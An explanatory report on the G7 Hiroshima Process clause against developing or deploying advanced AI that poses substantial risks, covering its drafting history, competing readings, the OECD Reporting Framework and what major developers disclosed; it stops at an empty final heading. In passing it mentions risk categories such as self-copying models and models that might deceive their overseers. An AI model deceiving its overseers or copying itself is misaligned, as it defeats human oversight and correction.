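# The Hiroshima Process clause against developing AI that poses substantial risks to safety

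## What is the Hiroshima Process, and where does the clause appear in it?

The Hiroshima Process clause is a sentence that appears, nearly word for word, in two voluntary documents on artificial intelligence that the Group of Seven (G7) issued on 30 October 2023. Under the clause, which ends with the words "thus not acceptable", organizations "should not develop or deploy advanced AI systems" in ways that are particularly harmful to people or communities, undermine democratic values, help terrorists, enable criminal misuse, or pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights.

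One of the two documents is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* (the Guiding Principles). The other is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023) (the Code of Conduct), which turns the same principles into more detailed actions. According to Sifted's *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023), the leaders of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States published both documents together with the European Union.

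The G7 (2023) leaders themselves issued a short statement with the two documents attached. In it they "welcome" both documents and call on developers of advanced AI to commit to applying the Code of Conduct. They do not separately call on developers to apply the Guiding Principles, and they do not mention the clause.

### From the Hiroshima summit to the policy framework

The Hiroshima Process, also called the Hiroshima AI Process or HAIP, is named after the G7 summit that Japan hosted in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May 2023. Three weeks earlier in Takasaki, the G7's digital ministers had planned talks on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Their *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) lists governance, copyright, transparency and disinformation as likely topics.

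On 20 May the leaders took up the plan. Their communiqué, excerpted in *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, gave ministers until the end of the year to hold discussions on generative AI through a G7 working group. The ministers were to get help from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 2019 AI principles the G7 already supported, and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which the G7 had helped launch in 2020.

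Over July and August, the OECD drafted a report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI. On 7 September, the G7 digital ministers endorsed the report and promised guiding principles and a code of conduct (G7, 2023). They also listed ten principles that developers might follow, from safety measures before release to work on technical standards. By October, the list included an eleventh principle, on data and intellectual property.

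The G7 members agreed on a text quickly. Asia News Network's *G7 reaches basic agreement on generative AI development guidelines* (2023), a report from the Japanese daily Yomiuri Shimbun, dates the agreement to an informal meeting on 9 October, on the sidelines of a United Nations internet forum in Kyoto. On 13 October the members released the draft, and the European Commission opened a survey on it. The law firm Covington (2023) gave the survey's closing date as 20 October, so outsiders had a week to comment. The leaders issued the finished documents on 30 October.

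On 1 December, the G7 digital ministers finished the year's work by endorsing a Comprehensive Policy Framework (G7, 2023). It has four parts: the OECD report, the guiding principles, the Code of Conduct, and joint projects on topics such as disinformation. The ministers also added the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, a new text meant for everyone from developers to users.

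The December principles reproduce the eleven headings from October and add a twelfth, on digital literacy and responsible use, but they leave out the October preamble, which contains the clause. In its place, the ministers encourage all AI actors to "read and understand" the October document, with due regard to their capacity and role. A business that only uses an AI system will therefore find the clause only if it looks up that document. The G7 had already said that the October text should apply to all AI actors "when and as applicable", and the omission did not change this.

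### The clause's place in the preamble

Both October documents have a preamble followed by eleven numbered items. In the Guiding Principles, the clause is the eighth of the preamble's ten short paragraphs. The first six cover the document's purpose, its readers, how the G7 means to develop it and how governments may apply it. In the seventh, the G7 asks organizations to respect the rule of law, human rights, due process, diversity, fairness, democracy and "human-centricity" when they design, develop and deploy advanced AI.

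After the clause, the G7 says that governments "must abide by" their obligations under international human rights law. It adds in the same paragraph that private companies "should" act in line with two existing sets of standards, the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises and the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights. The verbs differ because states have already accepted human rights treaties that bind them, whereas the G7 was offering organizations guidance, which is also why the clause uses "should".

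The tenth paragraph leads into the numbered list, which organizations are to follow in a manner "commensurate to the risks". The eleven items ask them to:

1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life;
2. find and fix vulnerabilities and patterns of misuse after release;
3. report publicly on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses;
4. share information about risks and incidents;
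5. adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management;
6. invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders;
7. develop ways to mark AI-generated content, such as watermarks;
8. give priority to research on safety and security;
9. give priority to AI that addresses problems such as climate change and disease;
10. help to develop technical standards;
11. manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property.

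All eleven items on the list are things to do. The clause, which is not on the list, is the only request in either document that an organization refrain from developing or deploying AI.

The clause's position affected how later work treated it. The G7 expanded the Guiding Principles into the Code of Conduct item by item. The first item, for example, calls for tests such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. In the Code of Conduct, the G7 added seven kinds of risk for those tests to cover, including help with chemical or biological weapons and models that copy themselves. It did not expand the clause, which is a single sentence in both documents, with no definition or example. Later work also followed the numbering. The December principles keep the eleven headings. *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the civil society group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP),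 describes the Reporting Framework, the OECD's voluntary questionnaire for developers, as covering the eleven actions.

### Whom the documents address, and with what force

The Guiding Principles are for organizations "developing and using" the most advanced AI systems. The G7's deliberately open list of such organizations includes bodies from academia, civil society, the private sector and the public sector. The clause therefore covers university laboratories and government ministries as well as technology companies. The Code of Conduct is worded more narrowly, as guidance for developers.

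The G7 defined "advanced AI systems" only loosely, as the most advanced systems, including the most advanced foundation models (large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks) and generative AI. It set no threshold for computing power or test results. The October consultation draft had covered systems "such as foundation models and generative AI", and the G7 narrowed this scope at a late stage by adding the words "the most advanced".

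Both documents are soft law, meaning agreed standards that are not legally binding. The Code of Conduct is expressly "voluntary guidance", which organizations "may endorse". Neither document has a penalty for violations or a body to rule on them. The G7 instead promised to develop monitoring tools with the OECD, GPAI and others, and encouraged organizations to set up ways of assessing themselves.

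The G7 also presented the texts as provisional, calling each a "living document" that its leaders promised to review and update as the technology changes. Organizations are to follow them "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules. Each jurisdiction decides what form those rules take. In September the G7 ministers had listed the options as legal frameworks, voluntary commitments, other instruments, or some mixture. The agreement therefore allows a government either to write the clause into law or to leave it to company pledges.

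### The drafting record

The clause entered the text between 7 September and the middle of October 2023. The September statement contains no prohibition addressed to developers, but one of its sentences may be a source for the clause. In Takasaki the ministers had said they opposed the misuse of AI "to undermine democratic values", suppress freedom of expression and threaten human rights. In September they repeated this but changed the wording to "in ways that undermine democratic values". The same six words appear in the Code of Conduct's version of the clause. The match suggests that the drafters worked from the September sentence, although the phrase is common in diplomatic texts and the match proves little by itself.

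The origin of the other items is harder to trace. When the ministers summarized the OECD report, they named transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety among the main concerns. They did not mention terrorism or crime, but their list was not complete.

Two drafts survive from October. On the 12th, Table.Media's *G7 ministers agree on guidelines for generative AI* (2023) reported that the news service Contexte already had the text, which Japan had not yet published. Table.Media's website holds a copy of a working draft, the G7's *International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023). It bears no date, but it still has unfinished edits in it and is probably the older of the two. The other is the public consultation draft of 13 October, the G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing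 Advanced AI systems* (2023), which ministers had agreed to put out for comment, according to the European Commission's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* page. The beginning of the clause changed from version to version:

| Version | Words that follow "advanced AI systems" |
|---|---|
| Working draft, undated | "are used to commit human rights violations or abuses, undermine democratic values" |
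| Consultation draft, 13 October 2023 | "that violate human rights, undermine democratic values" |
| Guiding Principles, 30 October 2023 | "in a way that undermines democratic values" |
| Code of Conduct, 30 October 2023 | "in ways that undermine democratic values" |

The drafters made two substantive changes between 13 and 30 October. They removed the violation of human rights from the start of the list, though "substantial risks to safety, security, and human rights" stayed at the end. They also reworded the sentence so that the final texts rule out certain *ways* of developing and deploying systems, whereas the consultation draft ruled out *systems* that do certain things.

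The rewriting was not thorough. In the Guiding Principles, "undermines" is singular to agree with the new phrase "in a way that", but the verbs after it ("are", "facilitate", "enable", "pose") are still plural, as they were when their subject was "systems". The ending, "and are thus not acceptable", is also left over from the consultation draft. The next paragraph also shows signs of hurry. In the draft, states had obligations "to ensure" that human rights are fully respected. The Guiding Principles have "to promote" instead, but the Code of Conduct, which the leaders welcomed on the same day, kept "to ensure".

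None of these papers names the government that proposed the clause or gives a reason for the change in its wording.

### Who supports the process now

Support for the Hiroshima Process has spread well beyond the G7. In May 2024, in a speech at the OECD, Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of governments. Newsday reported that it started with some 49 countries and regions, and by March 2026 it had 66. *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the members as of October 2025, which include India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates but not China.

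Companies and other organizations have their own group, the Partners' Community, which began with 16 members in February 2025 and had 38 in March 2026. Its members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, the World Bank and SaferAI, a European nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Both groups have grown since then. The Japanese ministry's lists, as reported by 春夏冬 (2026) in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, show 69 countries and the European Union in August 2026 and 52 partner organizations in October.

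The G7 still treats the process as current. Its digital ministers met in Paris in May 2026 and welcomed the Friends Group's expansion among developing countries, although their declaration does not restate the clause (G7, 2026). 春夏冬 reports that the ministers met again on 20 October and took the Hiroshima Process as one of the starting points for closer cooperation on the security of the most capable models.

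Joining either group commits a member to very little. The ministry defines the Friends Group as a voluntary framework of countries "supporting the spirit" of the process, and partner organizations support that spirit and the group's activities. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) announced an action plan in Tokyo on 16 March. The plan is the closest thing to a list of duties, but members carry it out "on a voluntary basis". It consists of workshops, training courses, shared case studies and websites. Adobe proposed a seminar on labelling the origin of digital content, SaferAI a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from AI, and a South Korean preparatory school a study comparing the Reporting Framework with the way schools govern themselves. The plan does not mention the clause, and membership does not require governments to legislate or companies to endorse the Code of Conduct.

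## What exactly does the clause forbid?

The clause has two official wordings, one in the G7 Guiding Principles and one in the G7 Code of Conduct, and most of their phrases match.

| Part of the clause | Guiding Principles | Code of Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Organizations should not develop or deploy advanced AI systems" | the same |
| Link | "in a way that" | "in ways that" |
| First harm | "undermines democratic values" | "undermine democratic values" |
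| Second harm | "are particularly harmful to individuals or communities" | the same |
| Third harm | "facilitate terrorism" | the same |
| Fourth harm | "enable criminal misuse" | "promote criminal misuse" |
| Fifth harm | "or pose substantial risks to safety, security, and human rights" | the same, less one comma |
| Ending | "and are thus not acceptable" | the same |

Changing "a way" to "ways" affects the grammar of the whole sentence, and changing "enable" to "promote" affects how many AI models the clause covers.

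A hypothetical case shows the differences. Testers at a company discover that its unreleased general-purpose model can find serious flaws in widely used software and write working code to exploit them. The company could release the model to everyone or give access only to defenders it has vetted, such as the software's maintainers.

### "Enable" or "promote"

A model enables a crime if it makes the crime possible, even if nobody at the company wanted that. A general-purpose model does this almost by definition, because the skill that lets it write a charity's appeal also lets it write a fraudster's. The G7 cannot have meant to rule out nearly every such model, as a literal reading of the Guiding Principles would, since the ninth principle asks organizations to prioritize advanced AI for climate, health and education. A workable definition of "enable" has to exclude crimes that people could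 commit just as easily without the model. The text doesn't indicate whether the definition should also exclude small increases in what criminals can do.

To promote misuse usually means to encourage it, for instance by advertising that a model will break into other people's networks. In a looser sense, anything that increases crime promotes it, whatever the company intended.

In the example, releasing the model to everyone enables criminal misuse, because people who could never have found the flaws themselves can now exploit them. The release does not promote misuse in the sense of encouraging it, as long as the company bans attacks in its terms of use and trains the model to refuse them. It may well promote misuse in the looser sense of the word.

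"Enable" is the older word and appears in the G7 working draft from October 2023. The G7 gave no reason for writing "promote" in the Code of Conduct. It may have wanted to go easier on developers of general-purpose models, or someone may have failed to make the two hurriedly finished texts match. A company that endorses the Code of Conduct has accepted only "promote", the narrower verb. But the Code of Conduct opens with the words "On the basis of" the Guiding Principles, so a critic could argue that the company should read "promote" in the light of "enable".

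### Ways of working, or systems?

The clause can be read as forbidding certain ways of developing or deploying AI. On this "conduct reading", a company can comply by changing who gets access to a system, what safeguards it uses, and what tests it runs first. The clause can also be read as forbidding certain AI systems altogether. On this "system reading", a company that finds it has such a system should neither release it nor keep building it, however careful the company is.

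The grammar of the Code of Conduct supports the conduct reading. "That" refers back to "ways", and every verb after it is plural to match, including the final "are thus not acceptable". The G7 therefore called certain ways of working unacceptable.

The Guiding Principles are harder to parse because they mix singular and plural verbs. A reader can treat "a way" as "ways", which gives the same result as the Code of Conduct, or attach the plural verbs to the nearest plural noun, "systems", which gives the system reading. The second option is less natural because it requires adding another "that" and makes the first harm a feature of the conduct but the other four features of the system.

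The October drafts give this reading some support, because they attached the harms to systems. Yet even the G7 working draft began its list with systems that "are used to commit human rights violations", and whether a system fits that description depends on what people do with it as well as on what it is. Unofficial copies add to the confusion. The copy of *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, has "in a way that undermine", so none of the verbs agrees with "way".

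Japan's government has published provisional translations of both documents, the G7's *高度な AI システムを開発する組織向けの広島プロセス国際指針* for the Guiding Principles and the G7's *高度な AIシステムを開発する組織向けの広島プロセス国際行動規範* for the Code of Conduct. The translators had to choose what each verb belongs to, and they chose the conduct reading. In both translations, all five harms describe a method (方法) of developing and deploying AI, and the sentence ends with the statement that "such ways of doing it" (そのようなやり方) are unacceptable. The translators kept the difference between the verbs, with 可能にし ("make possible") in one text and 促進し ("promote" or "further") in the other.

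The Japanese versions are good evidence of how the government that chaired the G7 in 2023 understood the clause, but they are only provisional, and the English texts stand beside them on the G7 page of Japan's foreign ministry. Other G7 governments seem to have left the clause in English:

- **French:** CNW's *Le Canada contribue à façonner le dialogue mondial sur l'utilisation sécuritaire* (2023), a release from Canada's innovation ministry, marks its links to both documents "(anglais)".
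- **German:** the government's working translation of the G7 (2023) leaders' statement mentions the two documents as an annex but does not translate them.
- **Italian:** the legal website Diritto Bancario hosts the G7 Code of Conduct in English.

The Spanish version of the European Commission's page on the Code of Conduct is a machine translation with a disclaimer, so its wording doesn't show what the drafters meant.

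Early summaries were split between the two readings. Kyodo's *G7 sets out guiding principles for AI developers to address risks* (2023) says developers should make sure the technology "is not deployed in a way that" causes the listed harms. Kyodo follows the conduct reading but omits development. AGORA's summary of the G7 Code of Conduct includes the phrase "Prohibits harmful AI applications", which is closer to the system reading, even though the Code is the document with the clearer grammar.

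The conduct reading is the stronger of the two, but even under it, some systems may have no acceptable use. If no available safeguard or limit on access would make a model safe to release, every way of deploying it breaches the clause, and the two readings lead to the same result. They differ on models that are useful to some people but dangerous if others can use them, like the one in the example.

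### The undefined words

Neither document sets a threshold for **"substantial"** risk in lives, money or probability. The G7 also did not specify whether a company should measure the risk before or after it adds safeguards, which can determine whether the clause applies. Without safeguards, the model in the example might let an unskilled attacker shut down a hospital's computers. If the company trains it to refuse such requests, watches for suspicious accounts and limits access to a few customers, the remaining risk may be modest.

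The text supports measuring the risk after mitigation. In Action 1, the first item in the Code of Conduct, the G7 asks for testing and mitigation so that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks". The risk a system poses, in that sentence, is the risk that remains after mitigation, and the clause also uses the verb "pose". In Action 4, the G7 asks organizations to keep proper documentation, particularly for advanced systems that "cause significant risks to safety and society". It would have little reason to ask for this if a significant risk were enough to forbid a system.

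The Japanese translation uses the same word, 重大な ("serious" or "grave"), for the "substantial" risks in the clause, the "significant" risks in Action 4 and the "considerable" negative effects in Action 1. It therefore does not support reading "substantial" as a higher bar than "significant".

An estimate of the risk after safeguards is only as reliable as the safeguards. In Action 6, the G7 asks companies to guard against "unsanctioned release" of a model's weights, the numbers set during training that make the model work. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without being monitored by the company or being on its customer list. The company in the example would have to include the chance of theft in its estimate of the risk, even if it never released the model.

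The word **"unreasonable"** appears in Action 1 and in the matching principle, but not in the clause. "Substantial" describes the size of a risk, while whether a risk is unreasonable also depends on what people gain by running it and how easily they could reduce it. A small risk is unreasonable if a company could have removed it in an afternoon, and a large one may be reasonable if the benefit is larger still. Giving the example model to defenders might be a large but reasonable risk. A company that followed only Action 1 could therefore accept a risk that the clause, on its face, forbids.

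**"Safety, security and human rights"** most naturally covers a risk to any of the three, as when a doctor warns of risks to the heart, lungs and liver. Read strictly, "and" would require a risk to all three, which would leave a large gap. This phrase became the clause's only mention of human rights after the drafters removed human rights violations from the front of the list. An AI system for identifying dissidents might threaten their rights without threatening computer security. Under the strict reading, the fifth harm would not cover that system, though the first or second still could.

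The flaw-finding model poses an obvious risk to security. To show that it also poses a risk to safety, one has to assume a further event, such as an attack on a hospital or a power grid. To show a risk to human rights, one has to assume another, such as the theft of private records. The strict version would therefore suit a company that wanted to avoid the clause.

The words "thus not acceptable" could be a conclusion or a further condition. If they are a conclusion, any conduct that causes one of the five harms is unacceptable. If they are a further condition, a company could argue that its conduct poses substantial risks but is still acceptable, perhaps because the benefits are great. "Thus" supports the first reading, because it presents the unacceptability as following from the harms. The Japanese translators also treated the words as a conclusion and gave them their own main clause.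 Their sentence lists the five harms without an "or" and could, in isolation, describe conduct that causes all five, but the "or" in the English text rules that out.

The clause covers development as well as deployment, so a company can breach it before having any customers. On the conduct reading, the obvious breach is carelessness, such as training the flaw-finding model on poorly protected machines or testing its attacks on a network connected to the outside world. Action 1 asks for tests in "secure environments". On the system reading, the company should stop work on the model as soon as it learns what the model can do.

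A company often learns that a model poses substantial risks only after most of the training is over, and no wording could have made it stop earlier based on results it did not yet have. The Code of Conduct partly allows for this. Action 1 calls for tests at several checkpoints. Under Action 3, companies should publish the results of red-teaming done to judge a model's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". Some models will presumably fail that test. The G7 did not specify what should happen to those models, and the clause does not call for deleting anything.

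"Deploy" may cover more than sales, since the G7 lists "deployment" and "placement on the market" separately. If the company's own engineers used the model every day to search for flaws, that could count as deployment. The clause omits "use", although the Code of Conduct as a whole covers "design, development, deployment and use". It applies to the organizations that build and supply a system, not to the burglar who uses it.

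### A fixed limit, or the top of a scale?

Action 1 is the nearest thing the G7 wrote to a list of examples for the clause. It names the following risks for companies to consider in their tests:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as making weapons easier to develop, including for groups other than states;
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities;
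- risks to health and safety, including from systems that can control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harm to society, individuals and communities, such as discrimination or breaches of privacy law;
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including help with disinformation;
- chain reactions that could affect up to an entire city, field of activity or community.

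Several of these risks correspond to the harms in the clause. Helping non-state groups with weapons is close to "facilitate terrorism", and the item on democratic values repeats the clause's phrase. But companies promise only to "devote attention" to the risks "as appropriate". The list specifies what to test for, but not which results should stop a release.

The cyber item has a qualification that bears on the example. Under it, companies should keep in mind that such capabilities could have "useful defensive applications" and "might be appropriate to include in a system". The G7 attached no such remark to weapons or self-replication. The qualification is hard to reconcile with the system reading, at least for cyber capabilities, because a capability that is appropriate to include cannot be enough by itself to forbid the system. The Guiding Principles have neither the list nor the qualification,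 so someone who relied on that document alone could hold the system reading without this problem.

The numbered actions apply in proportion to the risks, so a company with a weak model may do less testing than a company with a strong one. There are decent arguments both for and against reading the clause as proportional too.

Those who see an absolute limit can point to the text's layout and wording. The G7 attached the words about proportion to "the following actions", which come after the clause. It also asks for a "risk-based approach" to "these actions", which most naturally means the numbered items. The clause has no softening phrase like "While harnessing the opportunities of innovation", which opens the preceding paragraph. And "not acceptable" is an odd phrase for something that a company may accept when the benefits are large enough. On this view, if release to everyone would pose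 a substantial risk, the clause forbids it even if it would also help honest programmers find and repair flaws in their code sooner.

The other side can point out that "particularly" and "substantial" are matters of degree. A company can find out whether a risk is substantial only by doing the tests and analysis described in Action 1, and deciding not to proceed is then the strongest precaution available. Japan's guidelines for AI businesses, which the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications publishes in a provisional English translation, are an example of this approach. They repeat the numbered principles without the clause. Under a separate part on governance, each business is to analyse the risks and benefits of a system and then determine "whether to develop, provide, or use" it. The general principle on safety also lists avoidance as one response to risk, alongside mitigation,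 transference and acceptance.

Elsewhere, the Japanese guidelines flatly prohibit businesses from developing, providing or using AI for the purpose of manipulating people's decisions or emotions. A company knows its purpose before it starts, so it can obey this rule from the first day. A flat rule about substantial risks is much harder to follow because a company cannot know the size of a risk in the same way.

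The clause may be best read differently for each harm it lists. "Facilitate terrorism" has no qualifier such as "substantial", and it works well as an absolute limit because hardly anyone would defend a release that knowingly facilitated terrorism on the ground that it also had benefits. "Enable criminal misuse" has no qualifier either, but as an absolute limit it would forbid almost everything, so in practice a company has to add one. "Pose substantial risks" sets a threshold. Under the words "thus not acceptable", benefits cannot justify a risk above that threshold, but safeguards can bring the risk back below it.

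### The example, worked through

The table shows how the two readings and the two verbs apply to the flaw-finding model, assuming that a company measures risk after safeguards and that a substantial risk to security alone is enough for the clause to apply.

| Reading and verb | Release to everyone | Release to vetted defenders only |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct reading, "enable" | Breach, unless safeguards reliably stop criminals from using the capability | No breach, if the vetting works and the weights are secure |
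| Conduct reading, "promote" | No encouragement of crime, but probably a breach as a substantial risk to security | No breach, on the same conditions |
| System reading, "enable" | Breach | Breach, because the capability remains in the model whoever holds it |
| System reading, "promote" | Probably a breach as a substantial risk to security | Unclear: it depends on whether limits on access count as part of the system |

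The choice of verb matters less for serious dangers than for lesser ones. A company whose tool lets strangers break into widely used software may not "promote" crime, but the tool is still a strong candidate for the fifth harm, posing a substantial risk. A model that makes scam letters slightly more convincing enables crime, but its maker does not encourage crime by releasing it, and the added risk may not be substantial. The Guiding Principles could therefore cover that model even though the Code of Conduct would not.

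The choice between the readings matters most in the right-hand column. Under the conduct reading, the company may give the model to defenders, a decision supported by the defensive uses that the G7 mentions in Action 1. The system reading with "enable" forbids this, so the flaws stay in the software until somebody else finds them.

The danger of releasing a model also depends on when it is released. Suppose the defenders spend six months with the model and repair most of the flaws it finds. Releasing it to everyone would then be less dangerous than it would have been at the start, even though the model has not changed. On the conduct reading, the company could test again and might justifiably reach a different decision. It would have to check how readily the model finds new flaws and how many hospitals and small firms have installed the repairs.

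## Has anyone applied or checked the clause?

Nobody appears to have applied the clause by name, either to stop a release or to criticize one. Some leading developers have promised to hold back a model like the flaw-finding one if they cannot make it safe enough, but those promises are in their own policies. The OECD runs the G7's monitoring tool, the Reporting Framework, which collects descriptions of such policies, and publishes them without checking whether they are true.

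### How the Reporting Framework works

In their Trento Declaration of March 2024, the G7 members committed to monitoring the Code of Conduct, and their leaders reaffirmed the plan at the Apulia summit that year. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the OECD tested a draft questionnaire from 9 July to 6 September 2024 on 20 organizations from ten countries, including large developers, start-ups, research institutions and firms that audit AI. The G7 then planned to remove overlaps with other reporting schemes, build an online form and create a brand for participants.

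The finished reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025. The *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) from Business at OECD, which represents companies at the OECD, credits "leading AI developers" with informing the work. Some of the companies to be monitored therefore helped shape the questions.

A participating organization must answer every question, attest that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least once a year. If it has also committed to the Code of Conduct, the OECD lists it under the "HAIP Brand". The clause appears in the Code's preamble with the narrower verb "promote", so every listed organization has in principle accepted that version.

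Under its rules for participants, *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD will check that an organization is based in an eligible country, has answered all the questions, and has provided working links. It "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", and a listing does not certify that an organization complies with the Code.

The OECD can remove an organization from the list if its conduct does not match its report, for example if it promised to pause work on a dangerous model and then carried on. This is the closest thing the framework has to a penalty, but it depends on what the organization chose to report. A company that had never promised to pause could release the same model, breach the clause and stay on the list. The rules also do not specify who would investigate.

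On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, after a second pilot with organizations from seven countries. The new version is meant to be easier for small firms. It has more checkboxes, separates the questions for model developers from those for businesses that build or use applications, and covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. By the launch, more than 50 organizations had pledged to complete it.

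### What the OECD asks

The first questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. Each section heading gives the numbers of the actions it covers, and all eleven actions appear at least once. The clause has no number, and none of the 39 questions mentions it or is about a decision not to develop or deploy a system.

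Several questions do come close. The table compares them with their successors in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*.

| Topic | 2025 questionnaire | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that are too great | How the organization defines types of risk, "such as unreasonable risks" | How it sets the thresholds at which severe risks may count as "unreasonable" |
| The decision to go ahead | How it tests a system's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage" | Who decides on deployment, on what evidence, with which approvals and safeguards |
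| Care during development | When testing takes place in secure environments, "if at all" | Which of fifteen security measures it uses in testing |
| Systems it stopped or withheld | No question | Not part of the questions on risk thresholds or deployment |

The questions about thresholds use the word "unreasonable" from Action 1 instead of "substantial" from the clause, so a company can answer them without considering whether some risks are too large to accept at all.

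In Version 2.0, the OECD asks about severe risks that may be unreasonable "unless adequately mitigated". This implies that a company should judge a risk after adding safeguards, a point the G7 left open. The wording is evidence of how the OECD understands Action 1, and it fits the reading of the clause that safeguards can bring a risk back below the limit.

A company could complete the section on identifying risks without naming any risks that its own systems pose. It can answer the first question by ticking a box to say that it keeps an internal list of risks. If it has no formal thresholds, it may describe its "governance processes" instead. The OECD says a company "may" give examples of situations in which a system could pose "unreasonable or intolerable risk", but does not require them.

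The deployment question has a similar gap. It covers everything a company needs to approve a release, but a company can answer it in full without disclosing that it has refused one.

### What the first round showed

Published totals for the first round differ because people counted the reports at different times. The OECD published an initial 19 reports in spring 2025. A twentieth, from the Canadian firm TELUS Digital, followed on 28 May, and the OECD analysed these 20 in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025). Reports from Amazon, Hitachi, the Danish firm Milestone and the Japanese firm ABEJA brought the total to 24 by late November, and one from Infosys made it 25 on 29 December. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page mistakenly gives 25 as the number covered by the 2025 analysis.

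By 30 November 2026, the OECD had listed 35 more reports, for a total of 60. Ten of the new reports came from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and had no reports in the first round. The 35 did not yet include reports from Mistral AI or SoftBank, which had both pledged to use version 2.0. SoftBank had missed the yearly deadline, since its only report dated from April 2025.

The OECD compared the 20 organizations' answers on risk, transparency, governance and the other topics in the questionnaire. In one summary, the OECD (2025) reported that many were developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" to evaluate and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing and the use of AI tools to study how models behave. In another, it described their approaches to identifying risk as "as diverse as the areas of concern". Since the analysis relies on the organizations' own accounts, it is better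 evidence of what they chose to report than of how well their methods work. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, attributed the wide variation in the answers partly to the unstructured form.

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) gave a more critical assessment in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a review that the Brookings Institution published with the Center for Democracy and Technology. They read all 24 reports then available, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed people who had designed the framework or might use it. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the answers may not represent the wider AI community. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which had all submitted reports, donate to Brookings.

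Nine of the 24 organizations were Japanese and seven American. Eighteen had at least 250 employees, but three had fewer than ten. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organizations described company-wide practices, one focused on specific models, and ten covered both.

These differences made the reports hard to compare. The reports were also hard to verify, because most organizations did not clearly distinguish current practices from plans. They described their safety tests but rarely gave results such as error rates. For the clause, the lack of a clear distinction between practices and plans is the more serious problem, because a promise to withhold dangerous models means little if the process for identifying them is only planned.

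### What four leading developers reported

Among developers of the most capable models, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered the question on unreasonable risks in their 2025 reports without citing the clause. Two of the four did describe conditions under which they would stop.

Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains the clearest promise. The company tracks three dangerous capabilities: helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping with highly disruptive cyberattacks, and completing expert-level tasks autonomously. It may deploy low- or medium-risk models with appropriate safeguards, but high- or critical-risk models first need further review and stronger protections. If Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it will "pause development and deployment" until better protections exist.

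Microsoft's policy would probably cover the flaw-finding model, because attackers could use it against hospitals or power grids. The company could give the model to vetted defenders if the safeguards were good enough, and would have to pause if they were not. The policy is close to what the clause requires on the conduct reading, and it applies to development as well as release.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes two levels of capability. OpenAI needs sufficient safeguards before it can deploy a model rated "High" or continue developing one rated "Critical". The company also has a category of "unacceptable risks", which call for "redesign, escalation, or avoidance".

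The phrase resembles the clause's "not acceptable", but OpenAI defines an unacceptable risk as one above its own tolerance. Escalation also means passing the decision to someone more senior, who might approve the project. OpenAI also says in the report that a risk acceptable in one product may be high in another. As in the conduct reading, the answer then depends on how a company uses a model as well as on what the model can do.

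Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Some concern misuse, and others concern models that might deceive the people overseeing them. Google runs tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels, and then prepares a response, such as stronger protection of the model's weights or filters against misuse. In its answers on defining and testing for risk, Google does not promise to stop if those measures fail.

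Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is ten pages and refers readers to the company's Transparency Hub for most answers. The report contains neither the clause nor a condition for stopping. To find Anthropic's limits, readers have to follow the references to its voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Bogen and colleagues point out that the pages linked in such references can change. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* hub page now covers a framework for complying with SB 53, a California law on advanced AI that was still a bill when Anthropic submitted its report in April 2025. Readers who follow the report's references today will find a different account from the one Anthropic gave at the time. The page does name the Hiroshima Code of Conduct as a related commitment.

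The promises by Microsoft and OpenAI show that developers can turn something like the clause into a working rule. But they are weak evidence that the clause influenced either company, since both present the rules as parts of their own safety frameworks.

### What voluntary reporting can achieve

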